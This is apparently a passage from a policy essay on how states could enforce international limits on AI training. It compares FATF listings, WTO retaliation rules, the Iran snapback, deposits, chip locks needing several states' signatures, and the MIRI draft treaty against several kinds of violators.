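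Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question this explanation. In a later version of their study, they noted that gaps in the economic data had reduced Morse's main analysis from 47 listed countries to ten. When they included the rest, the effect fell to between 2 and 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no fall in foreign direct investment, World Bank aid or inflows of portfolio investment. Banks can consult dozens of other lists and buy detailed reports on individual clients, which tell them more than a judgement on a whole country.

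Other studies do find a loss. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that capital inflows fell by about 7.6 per cent of national income. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall in banking and capital inflows at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly national income, and finds a sudden drop when the FATF announces a listing. That timing makes it less likely that the country's other problems caused the fall, but the estimates are so far apart that the size of the penalty remains very uncertain.

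The lists may work even if the penalty is small, because governments expect it to be large. La Trobe University's *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that stories of economic harm were used to raise compliance, and that businesses and civil society used the threat to press governments for reform. A threat that relies on governments' expectations is easy to make, but a government with good economists may find out that it is exaggerated. Changing the law is also easier than applying it. The FATF reported in 2025 that nearly 70 per cent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had major or structural deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

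U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, warns that grey-listing can lead banks to withdraw and donors to reduce aid, which hurts lower-income countries most. The FATF asks governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid or the money that migrants send home. But governments do not order the banks to withdraw, so they can't easily tell them when to stop. Punishers also have less reason to keep a penalty proportionate when it does them little harm.

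### Copying the lists for AI

Several writers want to adapt this system to AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify whole countries. Other governments could then refuse to import products that rely on an uncertified country's AI, or refuse to sell that country specialised chips.

Shlomit Wagman chaired the FATF's risk group and ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Wagman proposes that independent panels judge both companies and states by their results. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and the rest would face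 rising costs. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but wants a wider coalition, such as the G20 group of large economies, to apply the pressure.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (September 2026) suggests that governments agree beforehand on warning signs, such as AI doing much more of the research on AI or a sudden rise in compute use. When the signs appeared, developers would slow or pause specified work. This is meant to make cheating easy enough to detect, and harmful enough to the cheater, that the two governments prefer to comply without trusting each other.

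An AI list would need companies to react to it as banks react to the FATF's list. Chipmakers, cloud providers, insurers and investors are the most likely candidates, but they have no reason to drop a profitable customer unless their own governments hold them liable for what that customer does. Passing liability laws would itself be a form of enforcement, which each government might leave to others. The FATF also fully reviews a country only about once every ten years, whereas a training run may last months. In *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model*, the Responsible AI Institute recommends the FATF as a pattern for the G7's work on AI but acknowledges that the FATF's compliance mechanism does not transfer easily to AI safety.

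A listing would probably do little to the United States or China. The grey list of June 2026 included Bulgaria, Kenya, Kuwait and Monaco, but no major power. The FATF decides by consensus, and both countries are members. In 2016 its reviewers gave the United States their lowest rating for failing to record who really owns American companies, but the FATF never listed the country. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not agree to Ukraine's requests to blacklist it.

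Even if reviewers could list a great power, banks would be less willing to leave it than a small country. A bank that leaves a small country loses a few clients, but one that left the United States would lose access to the dollars it needs for international business. Foreign banks could leave China more easily, although many of their largest clients trade there. Cloud companies might likewise refuse customers from a small listed country, but American ones could hardly leave the United States, and Chinese developers can use Chinese ones. An AI list would work best on countries that host data centres for others, because they depend on foreign chips and investors, and a violator may need them to get round an embargo.

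### Compensating the states that lose most

A punishment that costs most states little may still cost the violator's main supplier or closest trading partner a lot. Suppose that tariffs or market pressure have reduced the cost of punishing to 0.5 for nine of the ten states, so they join, but the tenth would lose 5. Like the state in the earlier example that depended on the violator for minerals, it needs at least 4.2 from the others to join. If each of the nine pays 0.5 into a fund, the tenth receives 4.5 and ends up 0.3 better off than if it had stayed out. Each of the nine also ends up 0.3 better off, because it gains 0.8 when the tenth joins and pays 0.5.

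If one of the nine states kept its 0.5, the other eight payments would total only 4.0, the tenth state would stay out, and the state that kept its share would lose 0.8. A larger fund would be less stable. If the nine agreed to pay 5.0 in total, one of them could keep its share and the remaining 4.4 would still bring the tenth state in. The treaty could prevent this by returning all the money unless all nine pay, provided the other eight would not cover a missing share themselves.

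States may find it harder to agree on how to divide the burden. Nordhaus left payments between countries out of his climate club because they can make agreements unstable. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the terms, two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and the cycle can repeat. A fixed formula, such as each country's share of the UN budget, would leave less to bargain over. The state that receives the money also has a reason to exaggerate its losses. The fund could therefore base its payments on trade statistics, make them in instalments, and stop if the state resumed its sales.

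Governments have compensated enforcers before, but unevenly. Under the UN Charter, a country that suffers special economic problems from carrying out sanctions may consult the Security Council, but it has no right to payment. Twenty-one countries asked for help over the sanctions on Iraq in 1990 and 1991. Donors raised more than 10 billion dollars for Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, much of it from Gulf monarchies that feared Iraq most. Bulgaria and Romania received far less for enforcing sanctions on Yugoslavia a few years later, although the sanctions depended on them to police the Danube.

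Barrett argues that paying poor countries under the Montreal Protocol shifted the cooperation problem without removing it, because rich countries then had to cooperate in paying for other countries' emission cuts as well as in making their own. The trade ban helped hold the agreement together while they did so. Payments may therefore work best alongside a penalty for staying out.

In an AI treaty, the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment would need compensation most. Other members could promise to buy the machines that the violator would have bought, so that they got something useful for their money. This would be expensive, since ASML alone made about 10 billion euros of sales to China in 2024, and the members might not have enough factories to use the machines. If they bought finished chips instead, they might have more computing power than the treaty allowed them to use for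 training. They could use the extra chips to run existing models, but inspectors would have more chips to monitor.

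## Punishments settled before the violation

Compensation reduces what a state loses by punishing, but each state still has to decide whether to punish after the violation, and the choice premise depends on that decision. If the ten states in the example could bind themselves beforehand, none could leave the punishment to the others. Governments have tried to bind themselves with voting rules. They could also use money paid in advance or, if engineers can build them, locks inside AI chips.

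### When punishment needs a new vote

The UN Security Council, by contrast, has to take a new decision for each violation, although all UN members have promised to carry out its decisions. Sanctions need nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions. The United States or China could therefore veto sanctions on itself for breaking an AI treaty.

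Permanent members also protect their allies. In February 2017, nine members voted for sanctions on Syria over its use of chemical weapons, and Russia and China vetoed them. That November, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN investigation that had been identifying who carried out the attacks.

No state has a veto in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article XII of the convention sets out how members can respond to a violation. The OPCW's Executive Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, the conference of all members may suspend its rights under the treaty. When a violation could seriously damage the treaty's purpose, the conference may also recommend collective measures. It has to refer the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council,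 where the permanent members have a veto.

Investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine in attacks between 2015 and 2018 that killed or injured thousands, according to DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to act. The Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* reports that the director-general confirmed in October that Syria had made no progress. In April 2021 the conference used Article XII to suspend Syria's rights, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Members had never used the article before in the treaty's 24 years, according to The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons.

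Syria lost its votes in the OPCW and the right to hold office there or stand for the Executive Council (Security Council Report's *OPCW C-25/DEC.9* lists the measures). Imposing these measures took almost no sacrifice from the other members, so they had no burden to leave to one another. But the measures also did Syria little harm. In November 2023 the OPCW's conference of member states recommended tighter controls on selling Syria certain chemicals and equipment, but each member was free to ignore the recommendation. Syria had still not regained its vote when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. A government that expected a strategic lead from a forbidden AI system would be unlikely to give up the system to keep a vote in an inspection agency.

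### Reversed votes at the World Trade Organization

In a reversed vote, a punishment goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. A state that wants to protect the violator then has to win a vote, whereas under the ordinary rule it may only have to block one.

World trade law changed from one rule to the other in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) was established. Until then, any member could block a ruling, including the country that had lost the case. In almost half a century, members authorised retaliation only once. In 1952 they let the Netherlands restrict imports of American flour, but it never did. Under the WTO, a country that wins a case may retaliate if the loser does not comply, unless every member objects. Since the winner is a member, it can always prevent a unanimous objection.

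Only the complaining country may retaliate, and only up to the value of the trade it has lost. It has a private reason to act because it wants its own exports back. But a small country may gain little from retaliating. Ecuador, the world's largest banana exporter, won a case against the European Union's banana import rules, and in 2000 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to 201.6 million dollars a year. Ecuador bought too little from Europe for tariffs to hurt European exporters much, and taxing European machinery would have hurt its own businesses. The arbitrators therefore also allowed it to suspend protection for some European copyrights and other intellectual property. Ecuador never imposed the tariffs or suspended the protections.

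The United States had won the same case. In 1999 it put 100 per cent duties on European goods such as handbags and bed linen, up to its own limit of 191.4 million dollars a year. The EU agreed in 2001 to change its banana rules. Ecuador took part in that settlement, but the United States had carried out the retaliation. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting countries sell retaliation rights they could not use, but WTO members did not adopt the idea.

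A violation of a compute ceiling might not reduce any country's exports, so no country would have the complainant's private reason to act. Even if the treaty authorised all ten states in the example to retaliate, each would do better by leaving it to the others.

Related decisions that still need everyone's consent can also undermine a reversed vote. WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear a case. A country that lost could then keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that could not sit. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case over its ban on exporting nickel ore.

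### The Iran snapback

The best-known reversed vote is in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments expected that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto the return of sanctions. Resolution 2231 therefore included a snapback, a rule under which the sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

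Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless that resolution passed, six earlier sanctions resolutions would apply again at midnight after the thirtieth day. A permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution, but could not use its veto to keep them lifted. Contracts companies had signed before the sanctions returned kept some protection. The arrangement was to expire in October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

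The rule left some questions open about who could use it. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected its claim that it was still a participant, and the Council's president took no action.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, France's representative said Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019. The delay looks like a volunteer's dilemma, since any one of the three could have acted alone at any time. But they also had reasons to wait, because they could use the threat only once and Iran had warned that it might then abandon the deal. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with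 inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and resumed serious negotiations.

On 19 September, four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia refused to accept their return. Its representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran called the sanctions "null and void".

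Russia argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves, and China blamed the American withdrawal. Iran began reducing its compliance almost a year after that withdrawal, according to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026). Resolution 2231 does not require a state to have kept the deal before it can complain. But Russia can draw some support from an older legal principle, that a state cannot claim rights under an agreement it has broken. UN officials consider the sanctions to be in force.

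The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise missile development. The European Union added its own restrictions within days, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that countries may now inspect cargo going to and from Iran, but it is unclear which will. China already bought about 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, expected the snapback to add legal risk and paperwork to Iran's oil trade, but said Iran could largely make up for this by selling more.

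Khatinoglu reported shipping data showing that Iran delivered an average of 1.38 million barrels a day to China in 2025, only 7 per cent less than in 2024. These figures are weak evidence about the snapback's effect, because the sanctions returned only in late September and do not ban oil sales. The war that began in February 2026 makes later figures even harder to interpret.

The effect on monitoring is easier to see. The snapback revived a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report on violations. The Council has to approve the experts by consensus, and it never approved the members the UN secretary-general proposed, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). By August 2026 the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on who should lead its committees (Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN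 Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). In June, Liberia had suggested that UN staff write temporary reports instead (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The United States has since sought a separate multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). Britain's ambassador insisted that the sanctions are still "binding on every Member State" (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026).

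The snapback restored a legal duty but not compliance. It removed the vote on whether to have sanctions, but each government still decides whether to search a ship or freeze an account. In the ten-state example, a legal duty would get a reluctant state to join only if the state lost more than 1.2 by openly ignoring it. The duty still helps governments that want to act, because they no longer have to argue about countermeasures. The drafters of an AI treaty could also extend the reversed vote to inspectors, who would stay in office until a majority voted to replace them.

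### Deposits that a violator loses

An embargo has no effect until customs officers stop goods. But if a state has paid a deposit in advance, whoever holds it can punish that state by keeping the money. In 2009, the economists Anke Gerber and Philipp Wichardt proposed a scheme in which everyone pays a deposit and gets it back only after contributing to the public good. If anyone refuses to pay the deposit, the scheme does not start and the others get their money back.

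States could also use deposits to deter second-order free riding itself. If each of the ten states deposits 1.5 and loses it by staying out of the sanctions, each has the same reason to join as under a penalty of 1.5. But no other state has to impose the loss, so the regress stops.

A deposit could also deter the original violation. Suppose that breaking the ceiling is worth *G* to a government, that inspectors catch a violator with probability *p*, and that they wrongly convict a compliant state with probability *f*. With a deposit of *B*, a violator expects *G* − *pB* and a compliant state expects −*fB*. The state complies if

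*B* > *G*/(*p* − *f*).

If a violation is worth 20 billion dollars and inspectors catch half of all violators without ever convicting an innocent state, the deposit has to exceed 40 billion. If they also convict a tenth of compliant states, the deposit has to exceed 50 billion. A compliant state can then expect to lose at least 5 billion through mistakes, and few governments would join on those terms.

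No realistic deposit would deter a government that hoped for a decisive lead. If it saw a 10 per cent chance of a lead worth 10 trillion dollars, the violation would be worth 1 trillion to it. If it had a 50 per cent chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to exceed 2 trillion, more than half of China's foreign-currency reserves.

Finding someone to hold the money is also hard. A rival would be tempted to declare a violation and keep it. A small neutral country might fear retaliation, as Belgium did over Russia's reserves. Five countries could each hold a fifth, under national laws that let them release the money or declare it forfeited only with a certificate from the inspectors. The treaty would also have to settle who receives a forfeited deposit. If the other members receive it, they have a reason to insist on payment, but also a reason to make false accusations. Giving the money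 to disaster relief would weaken both incentives.

The 1981 settlement of the Tehran hostage crisis used a similar arrangement. A billion dollars of Iran's frozen money went into an account in the Netherlands to pay whatever a tribunal in The Hague awarded to American claimants. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The money already in the account paid claimants without any new decision by Iran. But from late 1992 Iran let the balance stay below the minimum, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran was breaking its promise. A deposit therefore works best if the whole sum is in place from the start.

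### Chips that need several states' permission

A hardware lock could take away a violator's computing power without anyone seizing the chips. Each AI chip would contain a secure processor that checks for a digital licence, valid for perhaps a month. When the licence ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until it received another. A valid licence would need signatures from several states, each made with a key that only that state holds. A state that did nothing would be withholding its signature, so its inaction would help punish the violator.

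The treaty would have to set how many signatures are needed to keep a state's chips running. Suppose each of the ten states has a 2 per cent chance in any month of wrongly refusing to sign, independently of the others. If all ten have to sign, a compliant state's chips stop in about 18 per cent of months. If seven signatures are enough, the chips stop only when at least four states refuse, which happens in about 3 months out of 100,000. However, allies would often refuse together in a political dispute, so the real risk with seven signatures would be higher.

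A violator would then need seven states to keep signing, so bribing one would not be enough. But a single signature matters only if exactly six other states sign. A state that expects eight others to sign, or only three, can take a bribe and tell itself that its signature changes nothing. To deter this, the treaty could make it a violation to sign without a certificate from the inspectors, with the signer losing its deposit. If governments left renewals to a computer program, refusing would again require a deliberate decision, unless the program checked for the certificate.

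The cryptography is well established. ICANN, which manages the internet's address system, protects its master key by requiring at least three of seven key holders to meet in one building to unlock it. Protecting the chip is much harder, because the violator owns it and can take it apart. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could control which other chips an AI chip connects to, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They judged in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, but warned that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

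Later research supports that warning. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected parts of Intel and AMD server processors. With those keys, they could also bypass the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, hopes that governments will build locks with shared keys but assumes that parties to an agreement will not have such locks. Without them, Finke argues, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

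Governments may also refuse such locks because a state with a key could threaten to withhold its signature until it won concessions in a trade dispute. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20 chip, and the company replied that its chips contain no kill switches. If the United States and China each held keys to the other's chips, each could retaliate against an unjustified refusal to sign, but the dispute could then shut down both countries' data centres.

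A shutdown could also harm hospitals and banks that run on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart discuss a milder restriction that limits how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. For instance, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only slow ones to the outside. The group could then answer users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. If a licence renewal were refused by mistake, a lock that imposed this limit would do much less damage than one that shut the chips down.

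Chips without locks would remain a problem for years. Suppose a violator has a million locked chips and 200,000 older or home-made ones, and could train a forbidden system in two months using all of them. If the locked chips stop working at the start, training on the rest takes twelve months, which gives other governments ten more months to act unless better algorithms shorten the run. A country that makes its own chips, as China does, could also leave the locks out of new ones unless inspectors watched its factories.

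### Automatic penalties and mistaken evidence

An automatic penalty prevents free riding, but it also leaves states no chance to reconsider if an inspection wrongly flags a compliant state. Suppose that 2 per cent of states exceed the ceiling in a year, and that inspections flag 90 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of compliant states. In that case, 1,000 inspections would flag 18 of the 20 violators and 49 of the 980 compliant states, so only 27 per cent of the flagged states would have broken the rule. If a second, independent test of the same accuracy also flags a state, the chance that the state is guilty rises to 87 per cent.

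It therefore makes sense to begin with measures that are easy to undo. After the first result, the locks could slow the connections between the suspect state's chips, and its deposit could stay frozen. The state would forfeit the deposit only after the second result. If the second test takes two weeks, an innocent state loses two weeks of training. Waiting for that test before acting would let a guilty state complete almost a quarter of a two-month training run. A 30-day wait, as in the Iran snapback, would let it complete half.

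Governments can also put off graduated penalties if each step requires a new decision. Drafters could avoid this by making each step automatic unless a majority voted to stop it, but they would still have to keep the penalties moderate enough for officials to apply. After France and Germany escaped penalties for excessive deficits in 2003, the European Union adopted a reversed vote in 2011. A fine would take effect unless a large majority of governments rejected it, but the European Commission still had to recommend the fine first. When Spain and Portugal broke the rules in 2016, they faced fines of up to 0.2 per cent of national income, and the Commission recommended fining them nothing.

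A state might also escape punishment by leaving the treaty before it breaks the rule. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the quickest construction of any of the largest AI data centres. Deposits and locks would have to stay in place well beyond the notice period, or a government could recover its money and unlock its chips before starting the forbidden run. But Finke also expects governments to want a plausible way out, since their view of AI's risks may change quickly. The longer a treaty holds a departing state's money and restricts its chips, the fewer governments will be willing to sign it.

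## Enforcement in proposed AI treaties, tested on four violators

The AI agreements that governments were discussing in late 2026 include no deposits, chip locks, automatic penalties or any other way to punish a state. But researchers have drafted whole treaties, some with clauses on sanctions and the use of force.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They would also share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents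 would count. By mid-November neither government had publicly explained what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Their trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). If the truce lapses, other governments will find it hard to tell whether a tariff is meant to punish an AI violation or to win trade concessions.

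Leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called in September for mandatory testing of advanced AI models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories include the Netherlands, which can stop sales of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Even if the body convened states at a threshold, each government would still decide for itself whether to act.

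Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails: people should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public. These are mostly duties for companies. None of the three initiatives, as published or reported, includes a penalty for states that ignore it.

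### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, since revised. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual path to adoption, with secure communication channels set up before any negotiation over limits. The incident channel agreed in September would be an early step on that path.

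The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs above 10²² need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Parties must also move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, governs the treaty by consensus. Its members pay the whole regular budget, so the other parties get the inspections free, like the small members of Olson's privileged group. If one party complains about another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls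 "Protective Actions".

Protective Actions include hacking a project's computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. Article XII makes them a last resort. Outside emergencies, parties should first try trade or financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacks must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the attacked state's government.

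The parties also promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions. This addresses a real obstacle, since one state's loss from punishing rose from 2 to 9 in the ten-state example when it was threatened with retaliation. But the target of an attack will rarely agree that it was measured, and a state outside the treaty has not made this promise. Nor can the parties give one another new rights to use force against a state outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which many lawyers would not extend to attacks on an unfinished training run.

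In an earlier version of the treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article XII has the Council review each attack and report to a conference of all the parties. The later version drops the report, so states outside the Council have less chance to object. Under both versions, a party "may" take Protective Actions but does not have to.

MIRI confirms that the draft does not oblige parties to enforce the ban against states outside the treaty. They must only "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by others. A government that does nothing while the United States imposes sanctions therefore complies. The draft tries to make punishing less burdensome, but it barely affects two of the five premises, impunity and choice.

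Chips are an important exception. Parties must deny states outside the treaty any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence. A technical body has to approve every transfer of chips, and either Council member, the United States or China, can veto its decisions. Either could therefore stop shipments to a suspect without persuading anyone, and a party that shipped the chips anyway would itself be breaking the treaty. Other states punish the violator by doing nothing, as they do with locked chips that need regular permission. Either power could also use its veto to deny chips to a commercial rival that had done nothing wrong.

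A party that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that year it must send its large clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or disable them. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. The earlier text of *Article XV* sets the same terms but has an international agency supervise the departure. A government that planned to train a dangerous system would be unlikely to ship its chips abroad first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger arrangements, such as keeping important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them, but leave these out of the draft.

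### Audits, separate agreements and reputation

Scholefield and colleagues, in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a conditional treaty. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit developers above a compute threshold and could pause their work if the risk became unacceptable. Governments would give up less by joining, because development could continue until a pause was ordered. But the decision to pause would be hardest when a developer was closest to a powerful system and its government had the most to gain by refusing to stop it. An order to pause binds a company only if its government enforces it. If that government refused, the other parties would face the same problem as the ten states in the example.

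*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* proposes that states deal with AI's problems separately, so they could save their enforcement effort for rules they are tempted to break. But a state risks less by breaking one small agreement than a large one, unless the parties link the small agreements.

Finke relies mostly on loss of reputation as a penalty. This avoids second-order free riding, because governments give up nothing when they stop trusting a proven cheat. But a government that expects a decisive lead may not think it will need anyone's trust. Fear of losing reputation also deters cheating better than it deters withdrawal. Under the four months' notice that Finke recommends, a state could withdraw openly, train its system and truthfully say that it had broken no promise.

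Reputation also does little to make other states punish violators. If several governments stay out of the sanctions, each with an excuse, few people will remember which ones they were.

### Whether worried leaders would enforce

Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that leaders worried enough about AI to restrain their own countries would also enforce that restraint on others. Scher and colleagues likewise expect that leaders who understood the threat would probably be willing to stop rogue development, with limited military force if necessary.

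A government's decisions to restrain itself and to join sanctions both depend on how much it fears the violation, but they require different sacrifices. In the first example of the compute ceiling, a state that restrained itself gained 3 in safety and gave up 4. If the loss it fears is 10, restraint removes three-tenths of that loss. In the ten-state example, a state that joins the sanctions raises the chance of stopping the violation by 0.08 and gives up 2. The table compares the two decisions for governments with different values of *V*, which is how much stopping the violation is worth to them.

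| *V* | Gain from own restraint (cost 4) | Gain from punishing (cost 2) | What the state does unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.8 | Neither |
| 20 | 6 | 1.6 | Restrains itself only |
| 30 | 9 | 2.4 | Restrains itself and punishes |

A government with a *V* between about 13 and 25 is worried enough to hold back without being asked but still leaves punishment to others. The reverse can happen when a state loses less by punishing. If it lost 0.5 by joining, a state with a *V* of 10 would punish others for training that it would not give up by itself.

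Barnett's claim is much stronger if leaders fear for their country's survival. Suppose a government thinks a forbidden training run has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the country, and values the country's future at twenty years of national income. Stopping the run is then worth two years' income. If joining the sanctions raises the chance of success by one percentage point, joining is worth 2 per cent of a year's income, and the government should join even if the sanctions cost it 1 per cent. But a small country that adds only a hundredth of a point gains 0.02 per cent, so it would stay out of those sanctions even if its leaders sincerely feared extinction. The same fear would make a government more reluctant to attack a country with nuclear weapons.

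A bigger weakness is that many parties would have joined for reasons other than fear. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly all other states, including reluctant ones, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers fail. If a government signs so that it can buy chips, its signature is not evidence of fear. Even a worried leader may lose office before the first violation, and the successor may care much less about stopping it.

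### A small country outside the treaty

How much these gaps matter depends on who breaks the rule. Suppose a company moves its engineers to a small country that never signed the treaty, installs several thousand smuggled chips and starts training a model above the treaty's ceiling. The country has broken no promise, but other states may still refuse to trade with it.

The United States or China would probably act alone. If stopping the run is worth 40 to each, and cutting the country's banks off from foreign payments costs 1 and works half the time, either would gain 19 on average. The other parties would add little by joining, so their free riding would matter little. The premise that each punisher is dispensable therefore fails for the two large powers, and the premise that punishing is costly is weak as well.

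Each might still wait for the other, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If either could stop the run for certain and would lose 1 by doing so, the chance that both hold back is 1 in 1,600. It rises to 14 per cent if stopping it requires an air strike and the loss is 15. The most useful clause would name which power acts first, for instance the one whose companies made the chips or employed the engineers.

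When the violator is a small country, too much punishment is a greater danger than too little. A power that bombs a data centre gets most of the benefit, while neighbouring countries may have to take in refugees or lose trade. Under the MIRI draft, the Council reviews whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would probably be one of its two members and could block any finding against itself.

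### A middle power with its own data centres

Suppose next that a medium-sized oil exporter joins the treaty, buys 50,000 H100 chips and then expels the inspectors. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips need about a week to perform 10²² calculations. At the same rate per chip, the country would pass the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ in about five hours. A run a hundred times the ceiling would take about three weeks, and one a thousand times the ceiling about seven months.

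Nobody knows which of these runs would be dangerous, which is partly why Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low. The gap between the ceiling and the dangerous level also gives other governments time to respond. In three weeks, a ban on selling the country more chips would achieve nothing, and a trade embargo would barely have begun to hurt the country's economy.

Given seven months, trade and financial sanctions might work, but many countries would have to take part. The ten-state example fits this violator best, except that states that buy its oil would lose more than the others. One of them might drop out in return for cheaper oil, much as Argentina accepted a higher price for its grain. The United States could threaten foreign banks with secondary sanctions, though large oil importers would ask for exemptions.

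The suppliers' terms of sale matter most here. A country that cannot make its own chips may accept locks on them, or agree to keep half of them abroad, to get any at all. If the host switched off its half when the buyer expelled the inspectors, the three-week run would take more than six weeks. All the suppliers would have to insist on these terms, because any one that waived them could win the whole order.

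### An ally that makes chips

The countries best placed to punish others can also break the treaty. Suppose South Korea, the main source of memory for AI chips, lets one of its companies train a model above the treaty's ceiling. The United States protects South Korea and buys its exports, and the Netherlands and Japan supply machines for its chip factories, so these three would have the strongest means of punishing it.

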